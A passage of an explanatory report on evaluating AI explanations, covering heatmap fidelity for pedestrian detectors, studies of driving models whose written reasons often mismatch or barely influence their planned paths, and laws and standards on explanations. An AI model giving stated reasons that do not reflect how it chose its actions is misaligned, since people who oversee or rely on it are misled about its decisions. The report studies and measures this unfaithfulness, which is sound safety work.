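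| Crash investigator | Weeks | Fidelity and completeness for one decision |

The driver of a Level 3 car may do other things but must be ready to take over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to take over, so explanations are more useful to engineers and investigators. An investigator can recompute an explanation only if the car has recorded the camera images, the model version and any random seed.

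Many explanation methods are too slow for a driver. A heatmap that needs 2,000 runs of a detector would take 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time. Written reasons can be slow too. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1, an open driving model from NVIDIA, on one data-centre processor. The model took 8 to 15 seconds to produce a reason and a path for the next 6.4 seconds, which is acceptable for research, but a car would need a much faster version.

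### Heatmaps for pedestrian detectors

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) tested heatmaps for one pedestrian detector on two sets of driving videos, PIE and JAAD. The main method, D-RISE, hides random parts of the image 2,000 times and records how the detection changes. The study measured fidelity as the area under a deletion curve, where a lower score is better.

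Each heatmap is scored by the area under a curve, and a lower score is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation. But the curve starts at the strength of the detection, so a weak detection tends to get a small area whatever the heatmap shows. On PIE, the average score was 0.200 for the most confident third of detections and 0.083 for the least confident third. The correlation between strength and score was 0.76. An engineer who compared the raw scores could wrongly conclude that weak detections had the most faithful explanations.

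When Florez-Zela compared detections of similar strength, D-RISE still did worse on the PIE dataset in the three middle strength bands, by 0.034 to 0.048. A fidelity score measured on one set of roads may therefore not apply to another. EigenCAM, a faster method that runs the detector only once, was less faithful overall, and its fidelity did not differ significantly between the datasets.

The audit also left out the pedestrians the detector missed, because D-RISE can explain only detections. Of 6,000 labelled examples per dataset, the detector found no match for 1,614 in PIE and 1,253 in JAAD. An investigator would be especially interested in these failures. The omission also matters for explanation fairness. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite evidence that detectors more often miss children and people with darker skin, so an audit of detected pedestrians would leave out a larger share of those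 groups.

### Does the path match the stated reason?

Vision-language-action models combine camera images, language and driving. Four teams tested one such model, Alpamayo 1.5 (the successor to R1), and used different definitions of a match.

Four papers used different methods to check whether a driving model's actions match its stated reasons. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) judged 150 pairs of reasons and paths by hand. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) took the reasons that mentioned moving left or right and checked which side the path ended on. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare four steering and acceleration actions in rare situations, such as roadworks and accidents.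 *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) compared intended and actual changes of speed in a simulator.

| Team | What counted as a match | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The path performs the stated manoeuvre (sound reasons only) | 74% |
| Manalu and colleagues | The path ends on the stated side | 46% |
| Wagner and colleagues | All four actions agree | 16% |
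| Nguyen and colleagues | Speed intentions overlap | 13–100%, depending on the scenario and distance |

Some of the low figures probably exaggerate the problem. Yu and colleagues point out that following a bend can look like a lane change if the tester ignores the shape of the road. A car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend may still end up further left than where it started, which Manalu's test would count as a mismatch. Another model, AutoVLA, passed that test in 187 of 202 cases. In Nguyen's simulator, Alpamayo often slowed early and kept generating text about the need to brake after the car had almost stopped, which is a mismatch but not necessarily dangerous.

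Wagner and colleagues applied their strict test to ten models and found full agreement in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten, but all four actions matched in only 14% of scenarios.

Yu and colleagues also checked the reasons themselves. Of 150 reasons, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 sound reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

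A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although the numbers are small. The team built software to detect mismatches and scored it with F1, which combines the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding lane information raised F1 from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on which language model judged the match, but false alarms remained common.

### Does the reason influence the path?

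A driving model's stated reason can match its planned path without having influenced it. OneVL's reasons matched its path 39% of the time, the highest rate among the four driving-specific models in Wagner's study, but OneVL computes the path from internal data produced before the text. The text may still be accurate, since the text and the path could reflect the same internal decision, but the match rate can't establish whether it is.

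Manalu and colleagues tested influence by editing a model's reason while keeping the images the same. Even a harmless change of wording can move the path, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

They also blanked the cameras to see how far each model's path could move. These are average shifts in metres (ORION was tested on different scenes from the others):

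| Model | Reason deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The first two columns show the shifts beyond what a paraphrase caused. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most to a changed decision, but that moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did.

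Nguyen and colleagues found even clearer evidence that ORION does not use the meaning of its text. A test of agreement alone would have ranked ORION first of their three models, because its reasons matched its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases. They then inserted a reason that made the car plan to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect.

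The teams reached different conclusions about Alpamayo 1.5:

- Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of its reasons strong. Text about a nonexistent car ahead shortened the planned path by 0.39 metres at two seconds. When they kept inserting this text, the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds.
- Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, because they compare it with blanking the cameras.
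- Wagner and colleagues hid the reason from the part of the model that plans the path, and the quality of the path barely changed (4.69 with the reason and 4.81 without, out of 10).
- Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced the reason with contradictory ones and saw no change in the path, but they tried this on only one scene.

The first three results are compatible. Deleting the reason has little effect because the model can plan a similar path from the images, but replacing it with a false one gives the model conflicting information, which can change the path. The effects Nguyen found may also be larger than they would be on real roads, because the model had not been trained on the simulator's images and may have relied more on the text.

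A car is not always safer when the text explaining its decisions has more influence on its path. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear, the car should still stop for a pedestrian its cameras can see. A tester should therefore check whether the explanation normally reflects the evidence used to choose the path, and whether camera evidence can override the explanation when it is false.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reason.

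A model's written reasons can improve its driving without accurately explaining its decisions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the driving paths while the written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

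Testers also can't judge a model's explanations by asking it general questions about traffic. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what was affecting the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The models' scores were almost unrelated to the accuracy of their paths (a correlation of −0.1).

Developers can instead make the car carry out the actions in the text. Wagner and colleagues did this with a simple model of vehicle motion, which improved planning for eight of the ten models but worsened it for the two best planners, lowering Alpamayo 2's score from 5.06 to 4.69. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that most methods only encourage agreement between text and actions through training, while guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. Even with a guarantee, an investigator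 would need to find out why the model chose those actions.

### When fog changes the explanation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested robustness by adding noise, fog or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 driving scenes. Counting even a one-word difference as a change, they found that the wording of Alpamayo R1's reason changed in 17% of cases with light fog and 53% with heavy noise.

The path moved by 21.8 metres when the reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points on the path. By the paper's formula, they correspond to typical shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres at each point. The changes in the reason and the path may have a common cause, so the correlation doesn't show that the reason influenced the path.

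A driving model's explanation should sometimes change in fog. If the model can no longer detect the car ahead, an explanation that still mentions that car would be stable but wrong.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using changes in the reason as a warning while the car is driving. In real fog, though, the car has no clear image for comparison. It could add artificial noise and check whether the reason changes, but that would mean running an already slow model at least once more.

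### What Europe's aviation regulator proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explainability in its guidance on machine learning, alongside the assurance of the training process, operating conditions and teamwork between people and AI. Its later proposal, 2025-07, would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposed framework includes explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. The framework classifies AI systems by their level of authority, and a system's effect on safety also helps determine how much assurance it needs. A second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation rules. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

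A system's authority should also affect what it explains. If software suggests an alternative airport, the pilot may have several minutes to examine its reasons. If it controls the aircraft, the pilot may have only seconds to understand what it is doing and decide whether to take over.

EASA slides from November 2025 place over-reliance on AI under human factors, apparently separate from explainability. This makes sense because an accurate explanation may not stop a pilot from following bad advice, just as heatmaps did not reliably protect doctors from a biased model. A supplier should test both whether the explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its advice and how well pilots decide when they use it. These regulatory plans don't measure how well any cockpit explanation performs on either test.

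### What a failure rate for explanations would need

Safety engineers usually start with a hazard and decide how often it can be allowed to occur. For large passenger aircraft, a common target is that a failure that could cause a catastrophic crash should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a physical part fails by testing many copies of it, but how often an explanation fails depends more on the situations the model encounters.

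ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations, requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. Kuznietsov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the standard did not define those criteria for AI.

An equivalent for explanations would first need a definition of failure. For written reasons, failure could mean that the vehicle's path does not match the stated manoeuvre. Failure is harder to define for heatmaps, because nobody has established what deletion score is too poor to pass. The supplier would also have to specify the driving conditions, how testers choose the scenes, who judges the results and how many failures are acceptable.

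The study by Yu and colleagues has some of these elements. It defines a mismatch and reports 26 mismatches among 100 sound reasons, or 26% (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 35%). But the researchers chose the scenes for variety, so 26% is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

Showing that failures are rare takes many more tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 scenes without a mismatch. Even then, a car that produced one reason per second could average up to 3.6 mismatches an hour.

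Whether that is acceptable depends on how people use the reasons. A wrong reason on a passenger's screen may do little harm, but one that persuades a driver not to take over could cause a crash. The supplier would also have to repeat the tests after major updates, because results for one version may not apply to the next. In Nguyen's simulator, inserted reasons had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on R1.

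## What do laws and technical standards require of explanations?

None of the laws or technical standards described below requires a supplier's explanations to reach a minimum score on a test. Several require an explanation, and a few specify a quality it should have, usually accuracy. The most specific requirement is in US consumer-credit law, which since the 1970s has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

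### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organizations that use them, called deployers, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A system without heatmaps or written reasons therefore doesn't automatically break the rule.

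Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions, such as a refused loan, the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The wording leaves open whether a bank could comply by accurately describing how it used a risk score in its decision, without explaining how the model computed the score.

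Neither article mentions fidelity, robustness or explanation fairness. Sovrano and colleagues treated stability as mandatory when they scored explanation methods against the Act, but that was their interpretation. Article 15 requires suppliers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, but they have no matching duty to report how well explanations describe the system.

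Articles 13 and 86 also cover little of medicine and transport. Neither applies to AI in cars and aircraft, which fall under separate product laws and only a few provisions of the Act. Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage, but not medical devices in general, so a patient whose X-ray was read by a high-risk system would usually have no right to an explanation under it. Article 13 does apply to high-risk medical devices, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those limits.

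The amendment also postponed the start of the duties on high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason given in its recitals is that the technical standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The new Article 4a could also make it easier to check whether explanations are equally good for different ethnic groups. This check requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. Article 4a allows suppliers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It doesn't mention explanations, so it is unclear whether worse explanations for one group would count as bias. Suppliers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which would make it harder to repeat the check after retraining.

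### The European standards behind the Act

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a supplier follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, according to the Commission's request for standards. Article 86 is outside that range, so following these standards would not create a presumption that an explanation is "clear and meaningful".

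Only one standard written for the Act, EN 18286, has taken effect as a harmonised standard. It covers a supplier's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. Quality management concerns how a company organizes its work, so a supplier could manage its documents well and still produce poor heatmaps.

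The standards most closely related to explanations are still drafts. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight (AESIA, 2025). By July 2026, the committee had split it into three parts. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists these parts as under development. It also lists projects on bias, cybersecurity, data quality and the accuracy of computer vision, but none of the major projects it lists is specifically about explainability.

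The draft's section on human oversight comes closest to prescribing a test. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on interpreting outputs, how quickly people must react, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Because a test for automation bias examines people, it could show whether an explanation leads them to accept wrong advice. The clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed protocol. Public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, so its content may still change.

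### US guidance on medical devices

In 2024 the FDA and its counterparts in Britain and Canada published guiding principles on the transparency of machine-learning medical devices. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for cases where manufacturers may not be able to explain how a device reaches its results. An FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting performance for different groups of patients, but sets no minimum for how accurately an explanation must reflect the device's logic.

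A US statute gives explanations more legal weight. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The statute gives developers a reason to offer explanations, but it sets no test for whether the basis shown to the doctor is the one the software used.

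### ISO, IEEE and NIST

The main international document on explaining AI decisions is ISO/IEC TS 6254, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in September 2025. It offers guidance on choosing and applying explanation methods but sets no requirements that a supplier could fail to meet. About two pages cover how to evaluate a system's explainability component. The document also lists completeness among the properties of what an audience needs, in a sense closest to leaving out nothing the reader requires.

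The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines an explanation as either a rationale or a justification, put in a form that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected it. A heatmap that marks a tumour could therefore count as an explanation even if the classifier relied on something else. Buyers may copy these definitions into contracts, so a hospital that wants explanations to reflect what the classifier relied on should ask for a rationale.

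The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the decisions an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. This is close to fidelity but easier to achieve. Suppose the two tests in the toy risk model always agree and a retrained model uses only the first. An explanation that names the second test would lead people to predict the model's decision correctly for every patient, but it would give the wrong reason.

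The American engineering association IEEE approved its guide IEEE 2894 in February 2024. The IEEE page lists performance evaluation among the guide's topics. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the guide provides "measurable solutions" for evaluating accuracy, privacy and security. IEEE guides suggest approaches but do not require them, and the three criteria in the abstract do not include robustness or explanation fairness.

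A second, more ambitious IEEE project, P2976, is the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would define the requirements a system must meet to be recognized as partially or fully explainable. IEEE first authorized the project in 2021 as the *Standard for XAI*. That authorization was due to expire at the end of 2025, and IEEE approved a new one under the current title in November 2025. Certifying a system as explainable would not show that its explanation of one patient's diagnosis is correct.

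The clearest early statement of fidelity as a requirement came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its outputs, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design and confidence. NIST called the third principle "explanation accuracy" and distinguished it from the accuracy of decisions. The principles are voluntary and include no metric for explanation accuracy.

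| Text | Status in late 2026 | Is an explanation required? | Quality named | Mandatory metric or minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output | Sufficient transparency | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Adopted | Yes, for certain decisions | Clear and meaningful | None |
| FDA transparency principles | Voluntary, 2024 | Logic "when available" | Clear communication | None |
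| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published 2025 | No, it is guidance | Behavioural accuracy (in the draft) | None |
| IEEE 2894 | Active guide, 2024 | No, it is guidance | Accuracy, privacy, security | None |
| IEEE P2976 | In development | Only for systems claiming to be explainable | Not settled | Not settled |
| NIST principles | Voluntary, 2021 | Recommended | Explanation accuracy | None |

The Luxembourg sheet includes standards for testing the models themselves, such as an ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks and a specification on unwanted bias. A supplier could apply both and still not know whether its explanations are robust, or equally good for men and women.

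### What a US lender must tell a rejected applicant

US law on credit refusals shows how a legal duty can narrow the choice of metric, although credit is not a safety-critical field. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state its "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

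That amounts to a legal requirement of fidelity, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. A justification in the sense of the ISO/IEC draft would not satisfy it. Averaging over many retrained models can make reasons more stable, but a reason obtained this way would also fail the requirement if the model that rejected the applicant ignored that factor.

The notice requirement and its official interpretation remain in place despite recent policy changes. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated that the requirement applied in full to complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that statement in 2025 and narrowed other parts of Regulation B in 2026.

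Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which works only if the reasons are true. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their finances or correct an error in their records.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure works in three steps:

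1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and divide the difference in their scores among the factors using Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a version of Shapley's rule that takes the reference profile as its baseline.
3. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay, so a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default.

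Choosing the largest shares looks like a way of generating explanations, but it also implies a way of judging them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices with a fixed number of reasons k, it ranks every possible notice exactly as this metric does:

fidelity of notice N = correlation between [ s(x) − s(x with the factors in D reset) ] and [ share of N's factors that are in D ]

Here s is the score, x is the applicant, and D is a group of factors that the tester resets to their reference values. The tester draws each group D with probability proportional to 1/[C(m, |D|)·|D|·(m − |D|)], where m is the total number of factors, |D| is the number in the group, and C(m, |D|) is the number of possible groups of that size. A notice does well on this measure if resetting more of its named factors tends to lower s more. The measure is a version of faithfulness correlation, so an auditor can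 ask whether the law supports each choice made in defining it.

### A choice the law supports

There are good legal grounds for choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. This comparison also suits the purposes of the notice, because an applicant needs to know what separated her from approval, not from an ideal borrower. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the researchers' own example uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

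An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each percentage point of credit utilization (the share of her credit limit that an applicant has borrowed) adds 0.05 to the score, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.3:

| | Applicant | Reference just above the line | Favourable reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Credit history | 4 years | 5 years | 12 years |
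| Utilization's share of the difference | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| History's share of the difference | – | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The main reason is high credit utilization with the first reference and a short credit history with the second. Both calculations are correct, but if the applicant relied on the second, she would wait for years when she could qualify sooner by paying down her debt.

### A choice the law leaves open

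The law doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. B-Shap splits the 4 evenly between history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

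Suppose the utilization figure is a mistake. Correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, but the applicant has no reason to check it because the notice doesn't list it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The two tests in the toy risk model behave the same way.

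Ranking single corrections can also mislead an applicant who acts on the whole notice:

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named | Fall in score if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest B-Shap shares | Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when corrected alone | Short history, utilization | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Missed payments, and either utilization or short history | 7 |

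The third rule is a comprehensiveness test, and it seems the best fit for an applicant who can act on both reasons. It is less suited to finding errors, because it identifies only one of the two interacting factors and the mistake could be in the other. Dividing responsibility with B-Shap avoids counting the joint effect twice. The regulation requires the actual principal reasons but does not define "principal" for factors that interact, and its official interpretation does not require a single method.

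Shanklin and colleagues examine only which comparisons the metric should make. They leave how to score the model's response and combine the results to future work, so even this unusually specific law has not yet led to a complete test.

### Should standards fix metrics now?

One argument for standard metrics is that a supplier allowed to pick its own can usually find a flattering one, because different fidelity metrics can rank the same method first or near last. Shanklin and colleagues also cite research arguing that ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. Regulators can't easily prove that a system is not "sufficiently transparent" when nobody has specified a test, but a published method and threshold would give both sides something to check. Waiting to set standards can also delay regulation, and the EU has already postponed its rules partly because standards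 were late.

A bad metric would be hard to remove once it was in a harmonised standard, because authorities would have to presume that systems passing it complied with whatever requirement it covered. An exceptional measure to speed up the work, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), increases that risk by letting a draft that does well in public consultation skip the final vote. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a metric could take effect even after an expert had pointed out a flaw in it.

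Some published metrics have serious flaws. Most explanations scored zero on Monotonicity in one benchmark, and the Trust Score's fidelity formula gives higher scores to explanations that name features that barely matter. Peer review and replication can correct such mistakes in a paper, but they would be harder to correct in a standard because thousands of suppliers might already have built their products around it.

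Developers would also optimize for the metrics in a standard. If the standard measured infidelity by removing one feature at a time, the one-at-a-time explanation of the toy patient would get a perfect score. Suppliers would then have good reason to adopt that method, and the explanations doctors saw would omit the two tests that together account for 0.5 of the patient's risk. Developers could also train a network to score well on the chosen metrics, as DeepFaith does.

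The objections are strongest against a single metric with a single threshold for every use, and much weaker against rules on reporting. A standard could require suppliers to state what an explanation claims, which reference it uses and how they tested it, and to publish the results for each group of patients alongside those of a random explanation. Article 15 already takes this approach to accuracy by requiring suppliers to declare their metrics without setting a threshold. To make the tests harder to game, an independent laboratory could choose the test cases and replacement values after the supplier has submitted its system.

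Standards writers could add minimum scores later, for one use at a time, starting where the purpose of the explanation is clearest. For credit notices, a regulator could already require a reference close to the approval line and leave open how to treat interactions. For a hospital's heatmap, the regulator would first have to decide whether the map should show what the prediction depends on or what would be enough to support it, because the two claims need different tests.
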